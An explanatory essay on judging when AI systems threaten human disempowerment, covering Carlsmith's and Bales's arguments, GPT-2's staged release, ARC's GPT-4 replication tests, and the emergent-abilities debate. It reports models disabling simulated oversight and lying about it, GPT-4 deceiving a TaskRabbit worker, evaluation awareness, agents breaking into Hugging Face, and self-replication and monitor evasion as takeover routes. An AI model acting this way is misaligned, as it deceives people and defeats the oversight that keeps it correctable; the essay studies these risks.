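# Disagreement over When an AI System Becomes Dangerous, and the Difficulty of Predicting New Capabilities

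## What it means to call an AI system a disempowerment threat

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI systems, which learn from very large amounts of data and can then write software, answer scientific questions or carry out tasks on a computer. The fear that such machines might one day escape human control is about as old as computing. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. People now have to judge whether that fear applies to particular products. When a developer finishes a new model, its staff and outside testers study much the same results, but some conclude that the system could help take power from humanity while others see a useful tool with ordinary faults.

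Disempowerment here means that AI systems cause humanity a lasting, unwanted loss of the ability to steer its own future. This is a higher bar than causing great damage. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) notes that AI systems could seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering nearly everyone. He is worried about disempowerment imposed by systems outside human control, and does not assume that humans should always keep power. Disempowerment could happen without any single machine ruling the world, just as chimpanzees have no say in the world's future even though no single human rules it.

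In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three senses of "disempowerment". Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement, the sense closest to the definition above, means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People can be disempowered in one sense but not another. For example, Bales imagines AI systems that leave humans most of the Earth's resources and take the rest of the galaxy for themselves. People might then live well but have no part in the larger course of events.

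### Four parts of one claim

To call an AI system a disempowerment threat is to claim that it can do things that would help it gain power, that it is disposed to do them in at least some circumstances, that people have given it the access it would need, and that nobody would notice and stop it in time.

Capability is the part that developers test most, and it includes skills such as hacking and long-range planning. Disposition is harder to observe. A system is misaligned if it is disposed, in some circumstances, to pursue goals its developers and users did not intend. Power-seeking is acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence that nobody intended the system to have. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This was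 harmless, but the researchers could not have determined from the agent's behavior in training whether it had learned to collect the coin or to go to that spot.

What an AI system can access depends on human choices. A model with access to cloud computing may be able to copy itself elsewhere, unlike a customer-service chatbot without that access. Detecting and responding to a threat depends on people and their tools. In Carlsmith's easy case, a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the hard case, a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

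Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Omar, assess the same model. Both put the chance that it has the dangerous skills at 50%, the chance that a model with those skills would misuse them at 20%, and the chance that such a model gets the access it needs at 50%. The product is 5%. Ruth thinks the company's monitoring would fail against such a model 2% of the time, and Omar thinks 40%. Ruth's overall estimate is therefore 0.1% and Omar's is 2%, a twentyfold gap that comes entirely from their disagreement about the monitoring. A hard test of the monitoring might narrow the gap, but further proof that the model can hack would not. The reliability of the monitoring is therefore their crux, meaning a question whose answer would bring two people closer to agreement.

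The numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if each estimate takes the earlier ones as given. For example, a system skilled enough to break into a guarded network is probably also better at evading a monitor, so anyone who judges the monitor by its record against weaker models will underestimate the chance that this system evades it.

### Carlsmith's account of the decision to deploy

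Ordinary incentives strongly discourage releasing a misaligned system. Carlsmith points out that if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, and he cites an estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had direct costs of about $20 billion. He therefore expects systems that misbehave blatantly to stay in the laboratory, and worries instead about misaligned systems that are useful and behave well in tests.

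His account starts from a system that is in fact misaligned and asks what would lead its developer to deploy it anyway, that is, to move it from testing into a position of real influence. He separates what the decision-makers believe about the system from the costs and benefits they count. Several things affect how accurate their beliefs are:

- how much effort they put into gathering evidence, and how good their tools are;
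- how well they can foresee and control the circumstances the system will meet after release, and how closely those resemble the tests;
- whether the system deceives or manipulates the people testing it;
- their past experience with failures of this kind, and how prominent such failures are in the field;
- the general quality of their reasoning.

The item on deception sets AI apart from planes. A system with long-term goals would gain influence by being deployed, so it would have reason to behave well until then. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence that it is aligned. For example, a tester might think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and know that aligned models pass the test 99% of the time. If misaligned models pass only half the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. If they have learned what testers look for and pass 95% of the time, a pass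 lowers it only to 9.6%.

Testing can still help. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to show clumsy versions of the same behaviour first, much as children tell lies that adults see through, and he thinks other AI systems may help catch it. But he warns that success against the clumsy versions may not carry over to a system more capable than its testers. Tests can also be misleading without deception, because a model can behave well on every test for honest reasons and then meet a situation nobody thought to try. Misleading tests are already a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, an ability called evaluation awareness.

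Profit, prestige, power, the chance to cure diseases and the momentum of research all encourage a developer to release a system. So does pressure to keep up with competitors, which can grow with their number. The risk of lawsuits, a damaged reputation or an unreliable product discourages release, as do fear for one's own family and concern for everyone else. Some of the benefits arrive even if the system is misaligned. A company may expect to earn money from it before anything goes wrong, or expect any misbehaviour to be small enough to contain. A release alone is therefore poor evidence of what the developer believed about the system.

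### Probability and acceptable risk

Suppose Ruth and Omar now agree completely on the facts, and both put the chance that a release ends in disaster at 1%. Ruth accepts any risk below 5%, so she votes to release, but Omar accepts nothing above 0.1%, so he votes against. New evidence can bring their votes together only if it moves their shared estimate below 0.1%, where both would vote to release, or to 5% or more, where both would vote against.

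In a simple model, let *B* be the benefit of a release that goes well, *L* the loss from a disaster, and *p* the probability of disaster. Release is worth it on average when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). A 5% limit on *p* therefore implies that the disaster is 19 times as bad as the success is good, while a 0.1% limit implies that it is 999 times as bad. Ruth and Omar thus disagree by a factor of about fifty over how bad a disaster would be relative to a success, and perhaps over whose losses to count. Carlsmith notes that a developer who is not fully altruistic may accept a very different level of risk than society would, let alone future generations. He also concedes that real decision-makers need not calculate this way.

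Two people who both draw the line at 1% will also vote differently if one estimates the probability at 0.5% and the other at 2%. In their case, better evidence about the model could settle the disagreement. An observer who sees only the votes cannot tell whether people disagree about the probability or about how much risk is acceptable.

A percentage also needs a stated event and period. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. That figure covers every system anyone might deploy by then. A 1% chance of disaster from a single release is far more alarming than it seems next to that figure, because fifty independent releases at 1% each carry a roughly 40% chance of at least one disaster.

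### Stand-ins for a seizure of power

Developers can't test whether a model would disempower humanity by giving it the chance, so they measure capabilities that would help it do so. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in an area where success would be dangerous, such as hacking or working unsupervised. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers publish evaluation results in a system card, a report on tests and risks released with the model.

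Four abilities matter most as stand-ins, and each would meet a need of a power-seeking system. Hacking could bring it money, control of automated infrastructure and the computing capacity to run more copies of itself. Unsupervised work matters because a takeover would presumably require carrying out a long plan with many steps despite obstacles. A system able to do AI research might acquire the skills it lacks. Deception would keep people from noticing any of this. Bengio and colleagues also list persuasion, inferring what people believe and want, and the system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself.

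All of these abilities have limits as routes to power. Carlsmith argues that hacking should be judged by how well an attack works against the defences of its own time, which may also use AI. Research takes computing capacity and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence. Anything that needs a factory is hard to keep secret. A system that outperforms the best individual people may still lose to large organisations with good tools. A threat would have to combine several abilities over a long time in the real world. Bengio and colleagues say that the interactions between abilities are poorly understood and that it is hard to know where to set a threshold. The tests could also miss emergent capabilities, which appear in stronger models without anyone having predicted them from the results of weaker ones.

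Bales raises the more basic objection that humans would not necessarily become powerless even if AI systems became powerful. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do many things, from power-over, the ability to make others act as they otherwise would not. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, since money and technology help with almost any goal. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and also leaves everyone else better off.

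Bales argues that powerful AI would disempower humans only if further claims hold. One route is for AI systems to gain power over people. This is most plausible if force serves the systems better than trade, which is doubtful where humans can retaliate or find allies among other AI systems. The systems must also be strong enough to overpower people, yet weak enough to still benefit from human labour or have reason to fear human resistance. A second route avoids these conditions. AI systems whose goals would use up nearly all resources could ruin human life by taking what people need, without controlling anyone. Whether AI systems will develop such goals is an open empirical question. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants the assumptions of its best-known advocates, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that the arguments for those assumptions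 are speculative. He considers the matter unsettled but leans towards scepticism.

This objection affects how to read a system card. A high score for hacking is evidence about the first of the four parts, so a reader can accept the score and still consistently deny that the model brings disempowerment closer. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, likewise lists disempowerment as a separate step, after misalignment and power-seeking. She judged the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive", partly because there were no public examples of it in AI systems at the time.

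### The finding of February 2026 and the summer that followed

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and coped badly with surprises. They could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. Early signs had appeared in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal at all costs had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of future loss of control because they had different expectations about what future systems would be able to do, how they would behave, and how people would deploy them.

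The evidence behind that verdict ended in December 2025. The following July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the breach. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present "in a real system, not a laboratory". Detection and response had also failed. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's criticism of the network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

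The February verdict and the September brief conflict less than they seem to. Under the definition used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, people have lost control once they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down a system that acts on its own. That is a much lower bar than the one the experts had in mind in February, which was that people can hardly ever regain control. People halted the July attack, so it did not meet the February bar, but it showed that dangerous behaviour was no longer confined to clumsy laboratory demonstrations. The panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

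## GPT-2 and GPT-4: early warnings, early tests and what a safe record proves

Seven years before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 because it feared people might misuse it. In 2023 the company let outside researchers test a much stronger model, GPT-4, for an ability that a system would need to escape human control. Some people see both cases as early false alarms, while others see little connection between the harmlessness of those models and the risk from later ones.

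### The staged release of GPT-2

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and can then write by making one prediction after another. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI presented it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, with hand-picked samples that stayed coherent for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

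OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. These are all misuses by humans, and OpenAI expressed no fear that the model would pursue goals of its own. The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in its announcement, but The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* quotes it as a theme of the press coverage. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and wanted to give the field time to discuss the consequences first.

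Critics doubted that the delay would achieve much. The Gradient's essay described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of an earlier model, in a line of research that several groups were already pursuing. Some people pointed out that Photoshop had long allowed anyone to fake media. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking had never been so easy, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made the case for release because that side had received little careful attention. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

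In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each. The first version had been 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. The second, with 355 million parameters, was roughly a quarter. OpenAI judged that the second version carried a substantially lower risk of misuse than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar.

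In August, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

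In November OpenAI released the full model. Readers in the Cornell study gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, and the company took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. OpenAI also knew that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. On a website where GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts, a detector that classified both human and GPT-2 posts correctly 95% of the time would raise about five false alarms for each correct one.

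OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable. The finding is weak evidence that the full model would have been harmless in February, because the public did not have it during those nine months. The propaganda experiment showed that the concern about what GPT-2 could do was correct. How many people would bother to use it that way was an open question, and OpenAI had made no testable forecast about it.

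Staged release remained contentious. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it, but also describes how easily it can break down. Stability AI first offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the model's weights (its parameters) leaked 12 days later.

### Testing GPT-4 for autonomous replication

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers before its release in March 2023. They included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help. A system that could do this might keep running after its developer tried to switch it off. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment,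 Sato and colleagues, 2023) later used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a slightly wider set of skills: acquiring resources, making copies, and coping with new challenges in the outside world.

GPT-4 could only produce text on its own, so ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC also tested it on separate tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the server it was already using.

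Beth Barnes, who led the testing, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that her team first imagined the easiest path to a takeover and then tested the hardest steps on it. When the model failed a step, the testers asked whether slightly better tools would have let it succeed, and if so supplied them. Sometimes a person chose the best of several outputs or corrected facts the model had invented. A person also operated the web browser on GPT-4's instructions, because ARC expected developers to automate this soon. The purpose was elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. Such help makes a failure more informative, because the model failed under more favourable conditions than it would find on its own.

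In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which ARC had prompted to reason in writing, wrote that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone when a lie helped with a task its testers had set, but much weaker evidence that it would seek power in ordinary use. Barnes said that her team was mostly testing what models could do, and planned to work more on their dispositions later.

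In other tests, GPT-4 could describe a task but not carry it out correctly. For example, it could list the steps of a phishing campaign, but it would send the email before building the fake website the email linked to. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

OpenAI described large gaps in this test. ARC tested early versions of GPT-4, not the released one, which in some cases solved problems better and could take in more text at once. The earlier versions had failed partly because they were weaker in these areas. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the tasks in question. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge its abilities in this area, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments. The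 test supports only the narrow finding that early versions without fine-tuning failed even with human help. OpenAI, not ARC, described the model as "probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication.

Barnes did not expect the result to last. She was not concerned about models smaller than GPT-4, but wanted close checks on anything significantly more capable. Her threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. She thought developers should enlarge their models in fairly small steps and test at each step, both before training the next model and before release. She also warned that a model can become more capable after its tests, because people keep inventing better tools and prompts for it.

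### The open letter of March 2023

Shortly after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules requiring systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the total later passed 31,000.

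Some objections concerned the terms of the pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how to verify it. Spinellis complained in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while other companies, some of which employed signatories, caught up.

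Mitchell and her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender disagreed more deeply with the letter, which cites their paper on the dangers of large language models in a way they rejected. In a reply published by the research institute DAIR (2023), they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility away from the companies that build them. They named harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wanted regulation, but to make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products.

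In *AI safety*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that a pause was urgent if one accepted the assumptions of people who fear misaligned AI, but he had doubts about going that far. He had less sympathy for keeping AI tools from the public until researchers understood their social effects, and asked how anyone could study those effects before society began using the tools. He rejected any argument against AI that would also have justified stopping agriculture or metallurgy.

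Two months later, a much shorter statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman could consistently sign the statement after releasing GPT-4 that spring if he thought the danger would come from later systems.

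### The argument from failed warnings

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview on safety grounds. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, judged the model only incrementally better than other recent ones and felt that, to a certain degree, "we were played". When Anthropic later sold access to a Mythos model with added safeguards, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this a routine and traced it back to GPT-2. He still took the Mythos demonstration as a reason to improve both regulation and technical defences, though not as proof of an immediate threat.

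It is reasonable to trust a source less after false alarms. Suppose that Ruth, the less worried of the two engineers introduced earlier, thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. She expects a careful developer to warn about 20% of harmless models and an alarmist one to warn about 90%. After two warnings about models that prove harmless, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to about 5%, and give its third warning much less weight.

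But she must count all of the developer's judgements, not only its warnings. If it had also correctly declared a third model harmless, the chance that it is careful would be about 28%. Something similar happened with GPT-4. The people at ARC feared an AI takeover enough to test for one, and they reported that the model could not do what they feared. Any record of the judgements made by people worried about AI should include that result.

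Earlier warnings that did not come true count against a warning about disempowerment only if they concerned the same kind of danger, came from people using similar evidence, and were specific enough to be proved wrong. Precautions must also not be the reason the harm didn't happen. The GPT-2 warning fits poorly because OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda. The 2023 letter is closer, but its signatories did not predict that GPT-4 or its immediate successors would cause a catastrophe. They did insist that it was time to pause. Developers went on to train stronger systems, and no catastrophe has followed, which a sceptic can fairly count against the signatories' urgency.

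Showing that developers issue warnings for publicity would remove one reason to believe in a danger, but the sceptic would still need evidence about the models themselves to show that the danger is small. Similarly, if a smoke alarm goes off every night whether or not anything is burning, its owner learns nothing from the noise, but the house is no less likely to catch fire.

### Why a weaker model may say little about a stronger one

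GPT-2 struggled to stay on topic, so it could not have taken power from anyone, whatever its dispositions. It lacked capability, the first of the four parts of a disempowerment threat. Its record therefore doesn't show how a capable model would behave, or whether people would stop it in time. Ruth and Omar, her more worried colleague, would both have predicted that GPT-2 would be harmless. Since their views predict this equally well, GPT-2's harmlessness gives no reason to move from one view to the other.

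This reply needs some reason to think that danger begins above the level of the models already tried. It also needs a limit, because no evidence could change the mind of a person who responds to every harmless model by saying that the next one will be different. Barnes avoided this problem by naming an ability in advance, self-replication. Harmless models that lack this ability can't reassure someone who shares her concern, but that person should become less worried if models became able to replicate themselves, had real opportunities to do so unnoticed, and still did nothing harmful.

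### Ten harmless generations

Suppose that developers have released ten generations of models and none has caused a disaster. What is the chance that the eleventh will?

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a classic way to estimate the probability that the next generation will be harmful, given the record so far. It assumes that every generation has the same unknown chance of being harmful, and that at the start all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After *n* generations, of which *s* were harmful, the probability is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If none of ten generations was harmful, it is 1/12, or about 8%.

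Statisticians can also calculate which rates of harm the record rules out. If the rate is *r*, the chance of ten harmless generations in a row is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when *r* is about 26%, so 26% is the exact 95% upper bound, rounded to the nearest percent. Ten harmless generations are too few to exclude rates up to about that level, but they don't show that the rate is probably near it. To bring the bound down to 1%, developers would need 299 harmless generations in a row.

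The results depend on what counts as a generation and what counts as harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, and counting each size as a generation would give thirteen harmless cases instead of ten. Laplace's figure would fall to 1/15 although nothing new had happened. If an eleventh generation broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the figure for the twelfth would be 2/13, or about 15%, if the break-in counted as harm, and 1/13 if only disempowerment did.

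Ruth may also object to the starting point. Before any model exists, Laplace's rule gives the first one a 50% chance of being harmful, which hardly anyone believed about GPT-2. She might have other evidence, such as tests in which the new model failed to replicate itself, strict limits on its access, or Bales's doubts that powerful AI systems would take power from people. If she gives this evidence as much weight as 98 harmless generations, she starts at 1%, and ten real generations lower that to 1/110, or about 0.9%. Her low figure may be reasonable, but it rests almost entirely on her other evidence, so an opponent should question that evidence rather than the safe record.

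Omar objects to the assumption that the generations are alike. Repeated trials are a good model for drawing balls from an urn, but he thinks releasing stronger models is more like hanging heavier and heavier weights from a rope. A rope that has held 50 kilograms will probably hold 50 again, but having held 50 is weaker evidence that it will hold 60.

Suppose Omar initially thinks there is a 50% chance that none of the next twenty generations will be dangerous. He divides the other 50% evenly among the twenty as possible starting points for danger, so each gets 2.5%. Ten generations then pass without harm. This safe record lowers his estimate that danger will begin somewhere in the original twenty from 50% to 33%, because half of the possible starting points have passed. But it raises his estimate for the next generation from 2.5% to 3.3%.

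The rise comes from his assumption that the remaining starting points are equally likely, and a test of the next model could change it. Barnes's advice to enlarge models in small steps relies on such tests. It works if dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for testers to notice them early, but not if a model can gain one within a single step.

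## Experiments on whether new abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 two groups of researchers reported that language models had gained many abilities that weaker models showed no sign of. Critics replied a year later that the reported jumps came largely from the way people scored the tests. Later experiments have supported parts of both positions, and in a few of them researchers have tried to forecast when an ability will appear.

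### The claim made in 2022

As developers give a language model more parameters, text and computation, its average error in predicting the next piece of text (called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity) falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this regular fall with the irregular appearance of particular skills. Its clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a version with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the full model, which has 175 billion.

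A model's average score can rise smoothly even if its individual skills appear suddenly. If a test covers a hundred skills, and each goes from useless to perfect at a different model size, the average climbs one point at a time as long as those sizes are evenly spread. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. They add that developers can use scaling laws to estimate roughly what a generally better model will cost, which makes the investment less risky, but can't use them to predict which harmful things the model will be able to do.

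*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. For example, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Other examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

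One case shows how easily experts can misread a model's failure. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without the major changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

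Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, though larger models with 137 billion and 175 billion had not, possibly because PaLM's training data was better. If a regulator limited models to the size at which an ability first appeared, models below that limit could therefore have the same ability a year later.

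### Ten steps that must all succeed

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the researcher's choice of score can make abilities seem to arrive suddenly and at times nobody can predict.

If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

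| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of right steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

In a task that requires ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of completing the task. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 49 points, though the improvement in accuracy is half as large. Researchers who record only completed tasks will therefore think the model has suddenly learned something, even though counting correct steps would show steady progress.

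Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same pattern from a scaling law. Suppose a model with *N* parameters has an average error per token of (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where a token is a word or part of a word, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. The error then falls smoothly as *N* grows. If the error is *ℓ*, the model picks the right token with probability e^(−*ℓ*), and gets *L* tokens in a row right with probability about e^(−*Lℓ*). In the table, *ℓ* falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05. The exponent multiplies the error by the length of the answer, so success on longer answers stays near zero until the model is larger. The researchers concede that mistakes at different tokens are not independent, and use the formula as an approximation.

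Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. When each step has a 0.5 chance of being right, the model completes about one task in a thousand. On a test of 100 tasks, it will fail every task 91% of the time and look the same as a model that cannot do the task. A researcher would need nearly 3,100 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they accepted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many digits needed changing, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models gave the exact answer more often than chance.

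Schaeffer and colleagues next turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many researchers. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that one of Wei's lists had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring methods. The first gives a point only for an exact match with the right text. The second gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Under the second method, a model that gives the right option a 30% chance and a wrong one 35% scores zero, but it scores a full point once the right option becomes the most likely. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

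The researchers also produced an apparent jump where nobody had reported one. Networks that compress and rebuild pictures make smaller errors as they grow. When the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild pictures suddenly.

The rescoring is the strongest part of this evidence, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the score changed. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many tasks researchers had scored in those two ways. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models perform better but that nothing yet shows a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". The paper makes a narrower claim and does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. Schaeffer and his colleagues also could not run several of the models in which others had reported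 such abilities.

### What smoother scores leave open

Wei replied that the earlier reports were sound, because in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* notes that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. A researcher can learn from the near miss that the model is improving, but both answers are wrong and therefore useless to someone doing accounts.

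The same is true of many dangerous tasks. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes ten steps, and an intruder who fails at any of them gets nothing. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will break in on about one attempt in nine. At 95% it will succeed on most attempts, and the company will face a new kind of threat even though the model's skill grew smoothly. Longer plans are even more sensitive to the accuracy of each step. If a plan has 100 steps, raising that accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the chance of success from 0.6% to 37%.

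Real intruders can also correct mistakes or try again. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. A low test score is therefore reassuring only if failed attempts are expensive or defenders notice them and respond.

Smooth progress makes a forecast possible in principle, but testers have to know what to measure. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer's paper does not explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. Testers can score arithmetic digit by digit, but a plan to evade a monitor has no such neat divisions, and testers who measure the wrong steps could miss a model's improvement.

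Multiplying per-digit accuracies also explains less of a jump in scores when the answer is short. GPT-3's results in three-digit addition are an example. If we assume for simplicity that each answer has three digits and that mistakes are independent, the 13-billion-parameter version's score of 8% implies that it got each digit right about 43% of the time, and the full model's score of 80% implies about 93%. The smaller model was better at addition than its score suggested, but the full model was still much better.

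Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of score in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss improved in small models whose ordinary scores stayed flat. They accepted that ordinary scores can hide progress, but they could not tell from the loss at what scale those scores would start to rise. They also noted that some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to write a long answer without mistakes. Schaeffer attributes these jumps to the all-or-nothing scoring of each question, so a smoother score should remove them.

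*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a sudden improvement that appeared under three different measures. The researchers compared models by their loss in pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On MMLU and a similar set of exams called C-Eval, they recorded accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score. All three improved markedly only after the loss fell below the same value. OpenAI has since proposed basing shared limits on pre-training loss.

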